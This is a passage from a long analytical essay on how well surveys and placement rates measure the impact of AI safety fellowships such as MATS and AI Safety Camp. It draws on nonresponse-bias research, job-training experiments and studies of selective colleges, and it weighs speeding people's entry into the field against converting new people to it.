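| 0% | 36% | 100% | 16% |
| 26% | 50% | 72% | 20% |
| 50% | 63% | 57% | 27% |
| 65% | 71% | 50% | 35% |
| 78% | 78% | 46% | 46% |
| 100% | 90% | 40% | 100% |

The lowest figure is correct only if everyone doing alignment work answered the survey, which never happens. A pessimistic but believable assumption is that 50% of non-respondents do alignment work. In that case, people doing alignment work replied about twice as often as the rest, and the headline figure overstates the true share by 15 points. If 65% of non-respondents do alignment work, the overstatement is 7 points.

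As the second row shows, most alumni of these programs were doing alignment work in 2024 unless fewer than about 26% of non-respondents were, which is a third of the rate among respondents. The survey is therefore reasonably good evidence that most alumni were doing this work, but poor evidence that nearly four-fifths were.

Nonresponse matters more if independent research doesn't count. About 35 respondents had a job or internship in alignment, so the share of all alumni who had one could be anywhere from 22% to 76%, and we can't tell from the survey alone whether most did.

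A conventional margin of error, roughly 10 points either way for 56 people out of 72, would not reflect any bias from low response. It covers only the chance error in random sampling, and MATS's respondents decided for themselves whether to answer.

### Rare outcomes

In relative terms, nonresponse can distort small percentages, such as the 1.4% of respondents (one in 72) who were working on AI capabilities, much more than large ones. Alumni who now work on making AI more powerful might prefer not to tell a safety program, so this figure is probably too low.

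The true share of alumni working on capabilities is almost certainly higher than the survey's figure. Two alumni told MATS about such work too late for the statistics, so they must be among the 85 counted as non-respondents. Including them brings the total to at least three of the 157 alumni, or 1.9%, without assuming anything about the people who never answered. If 5% of the remaining 83 would have given the same answer, the share would be about 4.6%. Some of these people may still work on safety, since some alumni on safety teams at frontier labs ticked both the alignment and the capabilities boxes.

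### Does the later 80% figure settle the question?

In 2024, a reader asked MATS how many alumni worked at frontier labs. MATS replied that the survey data was incomplete, but that the information was usually public and it was separately researching where each alum had ended up. That research may be the source of MATS's later claim, repeated in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, that 80% of pre-2025 alumni went on to work on AI safety. However, MATS gives no method with the claim, so the 80% could also be based partly on surveys.

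If staff did look up nearly everyone, the match between 78% and 80% is encouraging. If the 80% had applied to the original 157 people and the respondents' figure had stayed at 78%, about 82% of the non-respondents would have been working in the field, slightly more than among the respondents.

The two figures cover different people, though, because the later one includes fellows from 2024. Everyone had also had more time to find a job by then, and the field was growing. "AI safety" is also broader than "alignment", since it can include governance and security work. A true share of 70% in early 2024 could easily have become 80% by the later count. The 80% therefore makes a very large bias in the 2024 placement figure less likely, but it doesn't rule out one of 5 or 10 points.

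MATS's 2025 survey suggests a larger bias. Its 123 replies would be about 28% of the 446 fellows that MATS reported around that time, and roughly 95% of the respondents it broke down by cohort were at AI safety organizations. If the true share were 80%, about 74% of non-respondents would be at such organizations, 21 points lower than among respondents. That gap is believable, but the calculation is only a rough check, because recent cohorts were overrepresented in the replies and the 95% figure conflicts with MATS's own summary.

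### Skipped questions

When someone takes part in a survey but leaves a question blank, survey researchers call it item nonresponse. How an analyst treats the blanks can matter as much as who took part. MATS counted alumni who left the funding question blank in 2025 as having received no funding. This may be right for most of them, but any error makes alumni look less successful than they are.

A percentage can also apply to far fewer people than answered the survey. In 2024, 54% of MATS's respondents, or about 39 people, had applied for a job and got past the first round. Of those who shared details, 64% had accepted an offer. That is at most 25 people, or about a third of respondents and 16% of all alumni. The 64% covers only candidates who got past the first round and shared details, so it is not the share of alumni who found a job.

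### The AI Safety Camp survey

AI Safety Camp's survey had a much lower response rate, just under 10% (24 of the 249 participants across all its camps). Four of the 24 (16.7%) believed the camp had been pivotal in getting them to start alignment research. Another eight said it had nudged them in a direction they were already taking.

Holton and Yagudin then made the harshest assumption, that the camp had been pivotal for none of the 225 others. That gives 4 out of 249, or 1.6%, less than a tenth of the survey result. If the camp had been pivotal for all 225, the share would be 92%. The survey had too few replies to narrow this range much.

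| Non-respondents for whom the camp was pivotal | All participants |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.6% |
| 4.2% (a quarter of the respondents' rate) | 5.4% |
| 8.3% (half the respondents' rate) | 9.1% |
| 16.7% (the same rate) | 16.7% |

Chance could also have affected the result. Even if the 24 respondents had been a random sample, four positive answers would be compatible with a true share of anywhere from about 5% to 37%. Elsewhere, the assessment mentions five respondents, not four, who called the camp pivotal, which would raise the survey result from 17% to 21%.

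In Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, Holton and Yagudin worried that people with very good or very bad experiences were the most likely to answer the survey, which would leave people with milder experiences underrepresented. They concluded that the survey's conversion rate was probably too high and preferred the 7.9% they got by tracking publications.

That choice was sensible, because the tracking didn't depend on who answered the survey. The tracking also suggests that the 1.6% is too low, since it found eight plausible conversions in only three camps, twice as many as the survey found in all the camps. If most of the eight are genuine, some non-respondents must have been converted too. The survey would agree with the 7.9% if the camp had been pivotal for about 7% of non-respondents, a little under half the rate among respondents. That rate is quite believable, but agreement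 between two such uncertain estimates is weak evidence for either.

### Does a low response rate mean a biased result?

A low response rate is a poor guide to how biased a survey's results are. *The impact of nonresponse rates on nonresponse bias* (Groves and Peytcheva, 2008) brought together 59 studies designed to measure nonresponse bias. It found very little correlation between the nonresponse rate and the size of the bias, according to the National Research Council.

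Two examples in the same review show how this can happen. The Pew Research Center compared an ordinary five-day survey with a 25% response rate to a longer, more rigorous one that reached 50%. The results were statistically indistinguishable on 77 of 84 items and differed by 4 to 8 points on the other seven. A Belgian health survey with a 61% response rate gave an estimate of poor health 19% lower than the census, which 96.5% of people answered. The Belgian survey was probably more biased despite its higher response rate, presumably because poor health itself affects whether people take part.

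The Pew comparison is only partly reassuring because half the people sampled for the more rigorous survey still didn't respond. If they differed from those who did, both surveys could be wrong by a similar amount.

More recent evidence from Norway is worrying. The national statistics agency surveyed people about how the COVID-19 lockdown had affected their work, and randomly varied the incentives for taking part. Researchers used this variation to test for nonresponse bias and found substantial bias. Participants still differed from other people after the researchers adjusted for observable characteristics. Standard methods of dealing with nonresponse gave either very wide ranges or estimates far from the truth.

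How much low response biases a talent program's survey depends largely on whether the decision to reply is related to the answer. In most household surveys on general topics, the link is weak. A survey that asks former fellows how much their fellowship helped them is closer to the worst case, because success and gratitude could affect both whether they reply and what they say. The same survey can also be accurate on one question and misleading on another. For example, non-respondents might be just as likely as respondents to have a safety job but much less likely to think the program got it for them.

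A 46% response rate is respectable for an alumni survey, but that is a low standard. The job-training charity Generation got 41% in its 2024 alumni survey, up from 27% a year earlier. EY's *Alumni Impact Report* (2026), on graduates of the University of Waterloo in Canada, had a response rate of 4.6%, which EY describes as comparable to the average for such surveys. EY weighted the replies and used them to draw conclusions about all the alumni it studied. By contrast, US government agencies must analyze nonresponse bias whenever they expect a survey's response rate to be below 80%, and MATS's survey would have been far below that.

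### Extrapolating to people who did not reply

In its impact assessment, ML4Good tried to extrapolate its survey results to non-respondents, which was a considerable improvement on common practice.

Estimating a result for all participants requires assuming an outcome for those who didn't answer. Suppose a bootcamp has 20 participants, 12 reply, and six of the 12 now work in AI safety. If the other eight have the same 50% rate, the overall result is also 50%, which assumes that nonresponse didn't bias the survey. If they have half the respondents' rate, two more people work in AI safety, for a total of eight out of 20, or 40%. If none of them do, the result is 30%. The estimate is therefore only as reliable as the evidence for the assumed rate. A program without such evidence would do better to publish all three results than to choose one.

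ML4Good also tries to prevent low response by requiring applicants to agree to complete surveys after the bootcamp, though they sign no formal contract. This probably helps, since people are easier to persuade while they still want a place, but they may feel little obligation two years later to keep a promise made on an application form.

### Remedies

The best remedy is to choose some non-respondents at random and follow up until nearly all of them answer. If MATS had picked 20 of its 85 non-respondents and found 12 doing alignment work, the estimate for all alumni would have been 68%. Allowing for chance, the true figure would probably have been between 58% and 78%. Those 20 extra answers would have narrowed the range from 54 percentage points to about 20.

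Following up a random subsample of nonrespondents works only if almost all of them reply, since otherwise nonresponse can bias the follow-up too. The National Research Council warns that such follow-ups tend to be expensive, but its examples are mostly national surveys. A fellowship with 85 alumni who didn't respond has their email addresses and knows their mentors, so it could try to reach all of them. A random subsample would make more sense for BlueDot, which has thousands of graduates. Staff should ask only one or two factual questions, because reluctant respondents tend to give lower-quality answers.

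Comparing early and late replies is cheaper. If 85% of those who answer the first email work in AI safety, but only 60% of those who answer the third, the rate among people who never answer may be 60% or lower. MATS could do this with its 2024 data, since several alumni replied in September or later. Two of the late respondents worked on capabilities, compared with one who replied on time, which hints at a difference, but the numbers are tiny. The method also assumes that late respondents resemble non-respondents, and they may not. In the Norwegian survey, incentives and reminder emails changed the mix of participants in opposite directions, so the people a program reaches with another email may differ from those it could reach with a payment.

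Weighting corrects for groups that reply at different rates. Suppose a program has 100 technical alumni and 50 policy alumni. Of the technical alumni, 60 reply, and 90% of those who reply work in the field. Of the policy alumni, 15 reply, and 60% of those who reply work in the field. The raw placement rate is 84% (63 of 75), but policy alumni are underrepresented in it. Applying each group's rate to all its members gives 80% (120 of 150).

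Weighting can work well when the groups used for weighting explain the difference between respondents and nonrespondents. In a US survey on adult education, women were more likely to respond than men, and weighting by sex corrected for this. Weighting could not correct estimates of volunteering, because volunteers were more likely to respond within every demographic group. Weighting alumni by age or degree would probably fail for the same reason if commitment to AI safety determines who replies.

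Talent programs know more about their non-respondents than most pollsters do. They have an application from everyone they admitted, often with a statement of motivation and a reviewer's scores, and MATS also has mentors' ratings of many fellows. Before using a survey, staff could check whether respondents had higher ratings than non-respondents. If so, the program would have direct evidence of how unrepresentative the replies were, and could weight them by rating to correct for the difference.

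Programs can avoid nonresponse for some outcomes by using public records, as BlueDot Impact did for its 2022 course. *Do AI safety talent programmes work* recommends the same approach, since jobs and publications are largely visible online. Some alumni are hard to find, as Clay's experience with LinkedIn shows, but not having a profile is a different problem from being unwilling to answer the program's questions.

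A LinkedIn search can't check what alumni say they would have done without the program. One respondent to the 2024 survey told MATS that they probably wouldn't have gone into technical research without it, but LinkedIn could confirm only the research job. A 100% response rate wouldn't solve this either, because all 157 alumni could answer sincerely and still be wrong about what they would have done.

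Programs can still use public records to test how representative such answers are, by comparing the careers of respondents and non-respondents. If their careers were similar, the answers about the program's influence would deserve somewhat more trust. The test would be limited, because two people with the same job at the same organization may disagree about whether a fellowship got them there, and the one who credits the fellowship is more likely to fill in the survey.

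## Do the people likeliest to succeed gain the most from a program?

There is no general rule. In US job training, where researchers measured gains with randomized experiments, people with good prospects gained about as much as people with poor ones, and staff were bad at telling who would gain more. In some other settings the strongest candidates gained the most, and in others those in the middle did. Studies of selective schools and colleges show that an institution can do little for its typical student and still greatly raise the chance of an exceptional career. None of this research covers AI safety, so it can't provide an estimate for any fellowship in that field.

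### Paying for placements

The Job Training Partnership Act (JTPA) program described earlier gave local training centers a financial reason to cream-skim. *The Performance of Performance Standards* (Heckman, Heinrich and Smith, 2002) explains that the government judged centers mainly by how many trainees had jobs at the end of the program or 13 weeks later, and by the wages of those who did. A successful center could receive a bonus worth as much as 20% to 30% of its regular budget and spend it more freely than its other money. None of the measures took account of what trainees would have earned without the program.

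The law also required centers to serve people who could benefit from training and who most needed it, but did not allow for these being different people. Elizabeth Dole, then Secretary of Labor, called JTPA the most successful training program so far because 68% of those who finished it found jobs. Critics replied that the centers had simply picked the most employable applicants.

Anderson, Burkhauser and Raymond (1993), in *The Effect of Creaming on Placement Rates*, studied how the choice of trainees affected placement rates in Tennessee. They estimated that the state's 71% placement rate would have fallen to about 62% if centers had chosen trainees at random from everyone eligible. Training only high school dropouts would have cut the rate by nearly a quarter.

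*Reality or Illusion* (1992), an earlier working paper by the same economists, describes the method. They had records of 9,109 adults who enrolled in 1987 and survey data on 1,335 eligible people in the state. They modeled who became a trainee and who found a job within three months of completing training, then used the model to predict placements under random selection. School dropouts made up 36% of trainees but well over half of eligible people. Mothers on welfare, however, were slightly overrepresented among trainees even though they were harder to place, so centers were not selecting only for likely placements.

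Based on the published figures, selection added about 9 points to the placement rate. It isn't possible to tell from the study how many of the other 62 points were due to training.

The 9-point drop is also uncertain. In the working paper, the drop was almost 13 points, from 69.4% to 56.7%, and over a third of it was attributed to the small share of trainees from cities, which could simply reflect where training places were available. Heckman and colleagues add that the comparison includes self-selection, since people in steady, low-paid jobs were often eligible but rarely took part.

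### What the experiment found

To learn whether the most employable people also gained the most, researchers needed to estimate what trainees would have earned without training. The National JTPA Study did this at 16 of the more than 600 centers. After staff accepted applicants, researchers randomly gave some access to the program and barred the others for 18 months. The difference in the two groups' later earnings therefore measures the program's average effect.

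An experiment doesn't show how much any one person gained, so Heckman and colleagues tried several indirect approaches. They first ranked each group by earnings and compared people at the same rank, such as the median woman with access to training and the median woman without it. This gives the right answer only if training leaves everyone's rank unchanged, which nobody can check.

Among women, the gain was zero up to the 20th percentile, where women had no earnings in either group. It was roughly constant between the 20th and 90th percentiles, at around $800 over 18 months, and larger in the top tenth. The pattern for men was similar but less regular. If the assumption about ranks is right, a center that served only the women with the worst prospects would have wasted much of its effort, but choosing among the rest would have made little difference.

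The economists also compared gains among people with different characteristics when they applied. The table shows two comparisons in which at least one difference was statistically significant. Aid to Families with Dependent Children (AFDC) was then the main US cash welfare program for families.

| Group | Usual prospects | Gain over 18 months | Gain over 30 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women receiving AFDC | Worse | $925 | $3,624 |
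| Women not receiving AFDC | Better | $712 | −$947 |
| Men with a job | Better | $2,839 | $6,328 |
| Men looking for a job | Middling | $719 | $3,022 |
| Men neither working nor looking | Worse | −$2,194 | −$2,726 |

Women with worse prospects seem to have gained more than other women, while men with better prospects seem to have gained more than other men. Neither pattern is secure, because the difference among women was significant only at 30 months and the difference among men only at 18. The 30-month samples were also less than a quarter of the size of the 18-month ones. Across all the characteristics, Heckman and colleagues found significant differences in four of 16 tests for women and one of 16 for men. Chance alone would produce about one in each set.

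Their last approach is the most relevant to placement rates. They grouped the men and the women into 43 overlapping subgroups by age, education, race, training center and other characteristics. For each subgroup, they compared the average gain with the short-term outcomes the government rewarded. If those outcomes were a good guide to gains, subgroups with more placements and higher wages would also have gained more from training.

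The outcomes the government rewarded mostly did not predict gains, explaining between 0% and 12.5% of the variation in them. The 12.5% came from a negative relationship, in which women in subgroups with higher wages at the end of the program had smaller employment gains. Of the 32 relationships the economists estimated, 20 were negative, and this was the only one significant at the 5% level. The best result for the government's measures was among men. Where their employment three months after the program was 10 percentage points higher, their earnings gains over 30 months were about $1,900 larger, but this narrowly missed significance.

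The gains of small subgroups are hard to measure, so the outcomes would have explained little of their variation even if a real relationship existed. A modest link in either direction is therefore still possible. The same economists returned to these data in *Do Short-Run Performance Measures Predict Long-Run Impacts?* (2011) and concluded that cream-skimming had done little harm and might even have helped slightly. They also warned that the experiment covered only people whom staff had already accepted, about a third of applicants at the center in Corpus Christi, Texas. Gains might have followed a different pattern among the other applicants.

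Heckman and colleagues reviewed six earlier studies. Four also found that short-term outcomes were a poor guide to long-term gains, and two had mixed results. The study most favorable to using short-term outcomes covered a program that trained people for a single occupation in high demand. Its trainees probably had little reason to go back to school afterwards, so their early earnings were a better sign of how they would do later.

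### Could staff tell who would gain?

*Screening (and creaming?) applicants to job trainings programs* (Bell and Orr, 2002) is the study mentioned earlier, in which caseworkers were better at judging people's prospects than how much they would gain from the program. It covered seven state programs that trained welfare recipients as home care workers in the 1980s. Staff selected the most able applicants, but this had no systematic effect on how much the programs achieved.

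*Program Applicants as a Comparison Group in Evaluating Training Programs* (Bell, Orr and colleagues, 1995) describes a program that gave participants four to six weeks of training and up to a year of subsidized work. Staff rated each applicant's potential from 1 (excellent) to 4 (poor), and researchers then randomly excluded some of the accepted applicants to form a control group. This design allowed a good test of whether the applicants with the most potential gained the most. The last group of applicants included 1,573 participants and 1,826 people in the control group. Among those in this group who had a rating, 86% of participants were rated excellent or good, compared with 44% of applicants whom staff rejected.

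All seven programs favored people with more education or work experience. In the control group, people with these traits later earned more even without the program, so the traits predicted success, but they did not predict larger gains from the program. Selecting for them therefore didn't make the programs more effective, though the programs still raised earnings substantially in most states.

Not every center cream-skimmed. *What Do Bureaucrats Do?* (Heckman, Smith and Taber, 1996) found that caseworkers at the Corpus Christi center preferred applicants with lower expected earnings, despite the bonus for placements, apparently because they wanted to help the worst off. The study found only weak evidence that they favored applicants who would gain more. This was one center among hundreds, but it suggests that wanting to help doesn't enable staff to predict who will gain more.

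European caseworkers, who decide which program an unemployed person should enter, have done no better. *Priority to unemployed immigrants?* (2019) examines training in Belgium. If caseworkers had matched people well, each program would have helped its own participants more than it would have helped other unemployed people. Only one of 30 tests showed a clear difference, and in that case the participants gained less. The programs' effects varied from person to person, so better matches were possible. Lechner and Smith's *What is the Value Added by Caseworkers?* examines the same question for Swiss employment offices in 1998, and Heckman and colleagues cite it as further evidence that caseworkers can't predict gains.

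Statistical predictions of need can also fail to identify who a program will help most. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, a 2025 paper on when to target by risk, discusses a study by Black and colleagues of services for people claiming unemployment benefits. A model's prediction of how long someone would stay unemployed was generally unrelated to how much the services helped them.

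### When prospects and gains are related

Newer studies have found some clear relationships, but they differ from one intervention to another.

*Heterogeneous Employment Effects of Job Search Programmes* (2017) reports that job search programs in Switzerland reduced participants' employment during the first six months, but less so for people who were unlikely to find a job soon. The reduction presumably occurred because participants spent time on the programs that they could have spent finding work. Assigning mainly people whom caseworkers rated as hard to employ would have made the reduction about 22% smaller. Caseworkers' judgments of prospects can therefore be useful, provided that someone has first measured how prospects relate to gains.

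*From Average Effects to Targeted Assignment* (Mascolo, Bearth and colleagues, 2024), a later analysis of Swiss data from 2014 and 2015, also found larger benefits for some disadvantaged groups. Programs worked best for people with a migration background from outside the EU. Temporary wage subsidies also helped people with less education.

Reminders to renew student financial aid had a different pattern. In the experiment by Athey and colleagues, which covered more than 53,000 students, reminders raised the share who applied on time from 37% to 43% in 2017 and from 38% to 50% in 2018. Reminding the students least likely to apply did very poorly. Reminding the most likely worked well, though not as well as starting with those in the middle. In one year of the experiment, reminding half of the students, chosen by the best method, would have achieved about 75% of the benefit of reminding everyone.

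In one experiment, the strongest small business owners gained the most. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026) reanalyzes the experiment, in which Hussam and colleagues had community members rank local entrepreneurs. The effects on profits were concentrated in the top third, and neither the middle nor the bottom third had a statistically significant gain.

These results make sense if the gain depends on what was holding each person back. A reminder helps someone who already means to apply, and money helps someone who has a good use for it. A job search course sets someone back the most if they were about to be hired. But these explanations come after the fact, and it would have been hard to predict all four patterns.

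### Selective schools and colleges

Selective schools and colleges resemble fellowships more than job training does, because they choose people who are already doing well. Their graduates' success also raises the question of how much they would have achieved anyway.

The best-known attempt to answer this question for US colleges is a 2002 study by the economists Stacy Dale and Alan Krueger. They compared students who had applied to similar colleges and received similar decisions, but enrolled at colleges that differed in selectivity. These students presumably had similar ambitions and looked alike to admissions officers. Those who chose a more selective college later earned about the same on average as those who chose a less selective one, although students from low-income families seemed to benefit from the more selective college. A weakness of this comparison is that students chose which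 offer to accept, and those who turned down a famous college may have had unusually good reasons.

*The Elite Illusion* reaches a similar conclusion about public schools in Boston and New York that admit students by exam. Abdulkadiroğlu, Angrist and Pathak (2014) compared applicants just above a school's admission cutoff with those just below it. The two groups were almost equally able, but those above the cutoff could attend a school with much higher-achieving classmates. For most students, this did little to raise later test scores.

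The schools had different cutoffs, so the economists could look at stronger and weaker applicants separately. Even the most able applicants near a cutoff gained little. The exceptions were minority applicants in Boston, who did modestly better in high school English, and a small group who applied for ninth grade and seemed to do better on the SAT reasoning test, a college entrance exam. The economists concluded that the gains in learning did not justify the intense competition for places.

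Chetty, Deming and Friedman (2023), in *Diversifying Society's Leaders?*, found much larger effects when they looked at rarer outcomes. They studied the "Ivy-Plus" colleges, which are the eight Ivy League universities plus Stanford, MIT, Duke and Chicago. To separate the colleges' effects from selection, they used the fact that decisions about applicants on a waiting list are partly arbitrary. Compared with attending an average flagship public university, attending an Ivy-Plus college:

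- raised the chance of reaching the top 1% of earners by 50%;
- nearly doubled the chance of attending an elite graduate school;
- almost tripled the chance of working at a prestigious firm.

These results are consistent with Dale and Krueger's. In an earlier abstract, Chetty and colleagues reported much smaller effects on average earnings and explained that this reconciled their findings with the older work. Suppose 10 of every 100 students would have reached the top 1% after attending a public university. A 50% increase raises that to 15. This is a large effect on a rare outcome, but 95 of the 100 students have the same result on this measure as they would have anyway.

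Even when a program has a large effect, many of the participants who succeed can be people who would have succeeded without it. In this example, 10 of the 15 top earners, or two-thirds, would have reached the top 1% without the elite college, assuming that attending it held nobody back. Attending almost tripled the chance of a job at a prestigious firm, so on the same assumption, a little over a third of the attendees who got such a job would have got one anyway.

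The study is less informative about who gains the most. Test scores strongly predicted success after college, but this doesn't show that high scorers benefited more from attending. The estimates also come from applicants close to the line between admission and rejection. Applicants whom every elite college wanted might have gained less because they had many other opportunities, or more because they could make better use of what the college offered.

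### What carries over to AI safety fellowships

The job training evidence is a reason for funders not to use placement rates as even a rough ranking of programs' effects. JTPA's placement measures were almost unrelated to gains, even though all the subgroups were in the same national program. AI safety programs differ more in length, teaching and admissions, so comparing their placement rates is probably at least as unreliable.

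There is also reason to doubt that reviewers can pick the applicants who will gain the most. MATS has struggled to predict even how mentors will rate its fellows. Mentors know their field better than most caseworkers know the jobs their clients apply for, and they spend longer assessing each person, but this should mainly help them judge research ability rather than how much someone needs the fellowship.

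The size of the creaming effect in JTPA does not carry over to AI safety fellowships. JTPA centers chose from a poor population in which many people would find some kind of job, and even the most employable trainees were disadvantaged. Far fewer people with technical degrees would go into AI safety by chance, and MATS makes offers to only about 6% of applicants. Selection could therefore add much more than 9 points to a fellowship's placement rate. The flat pattern of gains among JTPA trainees also does not show whether the top 5% of MATS applicants would gain more than the next 5%.

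The answer could also depend on which outcome is measured. Earnings have no upper limit, so a trainee who was going to do well anyway could still gain as much as anyone else. But a fellowship can't raise the chance of entering AI safety for someone who was certain to enter. Research quality has no such ceiling, and the people with the best prospects might gain the most on that measure, as the top entrepreneurs did.

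Exam schools are a poor guide to how fellowships affect hiring. A test score mostly reflects what a student has learned, whereas a fellow can get a job because a mentor recommends them or because an employer recognizes the program's name. Contacts and credentials may help explain why elite colleges have such a large effect on jobs at prestigious firms, although the figures above don't separate their effects from that of teaching. In a field as small as AI safety, a single reference could matter even more.

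It is less clear who would benefit most from those contacts. Newcomers have the fewest contacts, which may be why students from low-income families gained more in Dale and Krueger's study. But mentors may give their best references only to the strongest fellows. Some of the benefit may also come at the expense of other candidates for the same jobs.

Fellowships, like the home care programs, prepare people for one line of work, so early placements might be more informative than they were in JTPA. But an early count of placements could still miss fellows who go on to a PhD.

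Fellowships are also too small to answer this question quickly with their own data. The JTPA experiment had 18-month earnings data on thousands of adults, and most of its estimates of differences between subgroups were still imprecise. MATS has had 631 participants in total. Even if it began admitting applicants at random, it could estimate its average effect long before it could tell which kinds of applicants gain the most.

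## Is it a mistake to admit people who would have entered anyway?

Admitting people who would have entered anyway is not necessarily a mistake, because a program can get them into the field sooner, improve their work or help them start organizations. But it can do little to raise the chance of entry for someone already almost certain to enter. Such a person deserves a place ahead of a less certain applicant only if they would be much more productive or the program would save them a lot of time. How much either person adds also depends on who would otherwise have filled their job.

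### The case for admitting the strongest applicants

Ryan Kidd, who runs MATS, wrote in reply to Thomas-Walters's audit that the program mainly aims to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible. So it deliberately picks the strongest applicants and gives them mentors, colleagues, computing power and support staff. Kidd doesn't claim that most alumni would otherwise have stayed out of the field. A program that aims to speed up entry can succeed even if nearly all its fellows would eventually have entered anyway.

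Kidd explained the choice in an earlier comment on Holton and Yagudin's assessment of AI Safety Camp. Kidd wrote that training a researcher takes a long time and many people drop out. Much of what researchers need to know isn't written down, so they have to learn it from one of the few mentors available. Kidd added that MATS turned away many skilled researchers and engineers who had no better option, including some with experience in AI safety. Kidd expected that without programs like MATS, junior researchers would apply for grants, move to a research hub and hope that a mentor answered their emails.

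Mentors also limit whom MATS can admit. They volunteer their time, and Kidd considers them, not the fellows, to be MATS's main clients. According to Kidd, strong mentors are much rarer than strong fellows, and the best mentors want to work only with the best applicants. If a mentor would rather quit than supervise a promising newcomer, MATS can't give the newcomer a place with that mentor.

Kidd's argument that the best applicants would take a better offer if they had one is less convincing. Someone who accepts a fellowship in June probably had no better offer then, but might have received one by December. Kidd's account of researchers emailing mentors also describes a world without fellowships, whereas a funder deciding on one program's budget should assume that the others will continue. If MATS closed, many of its fellows could probably get into Astra, SPAR or LASR Labs, where they would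 take places from weaker applicants. Those weaker applicants would mostly be the ones left without a place, so MATS's existence may matter more to their careers than to its own fellows' careers.

If strong fellows are as plentiful as claimed, the applicants just below the line should be nearly as good as those just above it, and a mentor would lose little by taking one who needs the place more. Kidd disagrees, and worries that even slightly weaker fellows could do serious damage by wasting top mentors' time. The answer depends on how much weaker applicants get as a mentor goes down the list. MATS scores its applicants, but it can't observe how those it rejected would have done in the program.

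### Screening, matching and founding

Programs can also help the field by screening candidates for employers. In late 2025, John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS. Employers had too few senior people to train juniors, so they hired very selectively to avoid mistakes. They put the most trust in their own experience of working with a candidate, or a strong endorsement from a colleague who had worked with them, ahead of credentials, interviews and even publications. A fellowship lets a mentor watch someone work for months and then give that endorsement.

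Some employers wanted to observe candidates for longer because, they said, three months was often too short to distinguish an independent researcher from one who works well only under close supervision. Others suggested four-week work trials, which would let them assess four to five times as many candidates but would produce less research.

Thomas-Walters accepted that programs could save employers a lot of effort even if they converted nobody, and suggested asking hiring managers what they would have spent to find the same person. If a program places 50 people and saves 50 hours of senior staff time on each hire, it saves 2,500 hours, or about 1.4 years of one person's work. Even if a year of senior work is worth five years of junior work, the saving is worth only about seven junior years. Avoiding a few bad hires could be worth more, but nobody has published figures for either benefit.

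This service gives programs a reason to cream-skim. An offer from MATS impresses employers partly because only about 6% of applicants get one. If MATS instead admitted the people it would help most, its name would be a weaker sign of ability, though a mentor's reference would still be useful. But a program could provide the part of the signal that comes from admission much more cheaply by telling employers whom it had selected and not running the fellowship. And when the program's name gets a fellow a job ahead of an equally good candidate, it helps the fellow without helping the field.

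Programs may also help by matching people to suitable roles. One commenter on the audit observed that many people default to technical research when their skills would be more useful in a senior operations or governance role. A program that moved such a person into one of those roles would make their work more useful, even if they would have entered the field anyway.

Helping to found organizations may be worth more than either, and Apollo Research's founder says MATS did this. Jesse Hoogland of Timaeus, another research organization with MATS alumni among its founders, was more cautious. Hoogland thought something like Timaeus's research agenda would probably have emerged anyway, but more than a year later. These are the founders' own judgments, and they have reason to be grateful to MATS. But someone exaggerating its role would be unlikely to volunteer, as Hoogland did, that the agenda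 would probably have existed anyway.

### How much time do programs save?

The best published figures on acceleration come from MATS's 2024 alumni survey, in which 10% of alumni thought the program had brought their publication forward by more than six months, and 14% by one to six months. Another 8% thought it had made the publication much better.

These percentages probably apply only to alumni who had published. The 78% who thought their publication might not exist without MATS can't be a share of all respondents, because only 68% had published. If the percentages are of the roughly 49 people with a publication, about five gained more than six months and about seven gained one to six months.

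The answers are also hard to interpret. One respondent, who had organized two conferences, gave MATS three mutually exclusive answers about them: they probably wouldn't have happened without the program, the program sped them up by less than six months, and it sped them up by more than six months. And even if a paper comes out six months early, its author may not have entered the field six months early.

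Individual accounts come closer to describing earlier entry. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, Coefficient Giving grantmaker Asya Bergal quotes Julian Hazell, who worked on AI governance at the same funder. Hazell would probably have entered the field anyway, but credits the GovAI fellowship and a career grant with making them useful much sooner. Another colleague, Catherine Brewer, guessed that knowing people at Oxford who were thinking about AI safety had saved "like six months or something", which then led to a summer fellowship. Bergal acknowledges having picked the testimonials, so they show that acceleration happens but not how often.

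A fellowship can also slow someone down. One MATS alumnus thought they might have become a better engineer if they had stayed in their machine learning job, where the technical problems were harder.

### Six months sooner, or a new career?

Acceleration and conversion can be compared by counting the extra years of work each adds to the field. A program that gets 50 people into the field six months early adds 25 person-years, the same as a program that converts five people who each stay for five years. The first program adds this work even though all 50 would have entered anyway, so it has no effect on how many people eventually enter.

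Whether the two remain equal depends on how long converts stay and on whether early years matter more. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, commissioned cost-effectiveness models of programs like these. In the models, research done next year is worth 20% less than research done today, and the center thought even 30% less was plausible. It reasoned that new research areas often grow exponentially, so people who arrive early have more influence. If interpretability research, which studies the inner workings of AI models, had begun a year earlier, the area might now have 20% more researchers.

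It also described the opposite view, that the most useful safety research will require more advanced AI models and better concepts. With the 20% discount, a year of research today is worth six years of research done eight years from now, about when a current undergraduate might finish a PhD. If research instead becomes 20% more valuable each year, a year of research today is worth less than a quarter of a year of research done then.

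The table applies these assumptions to five converts who start immediately. Values are in person-years over the first year, so the 50 accelerated people count as 25 in every column.

| Each convert stays | All years equal | Each year worth 20% less than the last | Each year worth 20% more than the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 10 | 9 | 11 |
| 5 years | 25 | 17 | 37 |
| 10 years | 50 | 22 | 130 |

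If all years count equally, the converts are worth more whenever they stay longer than five years. With the 20% discount, they are worth at most 25 first-year equivalents however long they stay, because even an endless career adds up to only five.

Converts may also need more training before they contribute. In a discussion of Arb Research's assessment of AI Safety Camp, Holton noted that a three-year delay would roughly halve a new researcher's value at that discount. Five converts who started three years late and stayed for five years would then be worth about 9 instead of 17. But such a long delay may now be unusual, as Bergal reports that people, including some university students, often go from getting involved to doing useful work in less than a year.

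The figure for acceleration also depends on the assumption that people who enter early don't leave early. If everyone instead burned out after exactly five years, starting six months sooner would add no working time and would be valuable only if early years matter more. With the 20% discount, the 50 accelerated people would be worth about 18 instead of 25.

People who expect powerful AI soon have more reason to favor acceleration. Kidd thinks AI will probably match people at most tasks within a few years. If only the next three years matter, five converts can contribute at most 15 person-years, while 50 accelerated people still contribute 25. But very short timelines could make both kinds of newcomers less useful. A commenter on Bergal's essay guessed that about half the people who start work on AI safety in the coming year will never catch up with AI systems' research ability.

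BlueDot classified 85 people from its 2022 course as accelerated. To match the course's 20 converts, each of them would have had to arrive about 14 months sooner than they otherwise would have, assuming the converts stay for five years and all years count equally. BlueDot hasn't published an estimate of how much time they saved.

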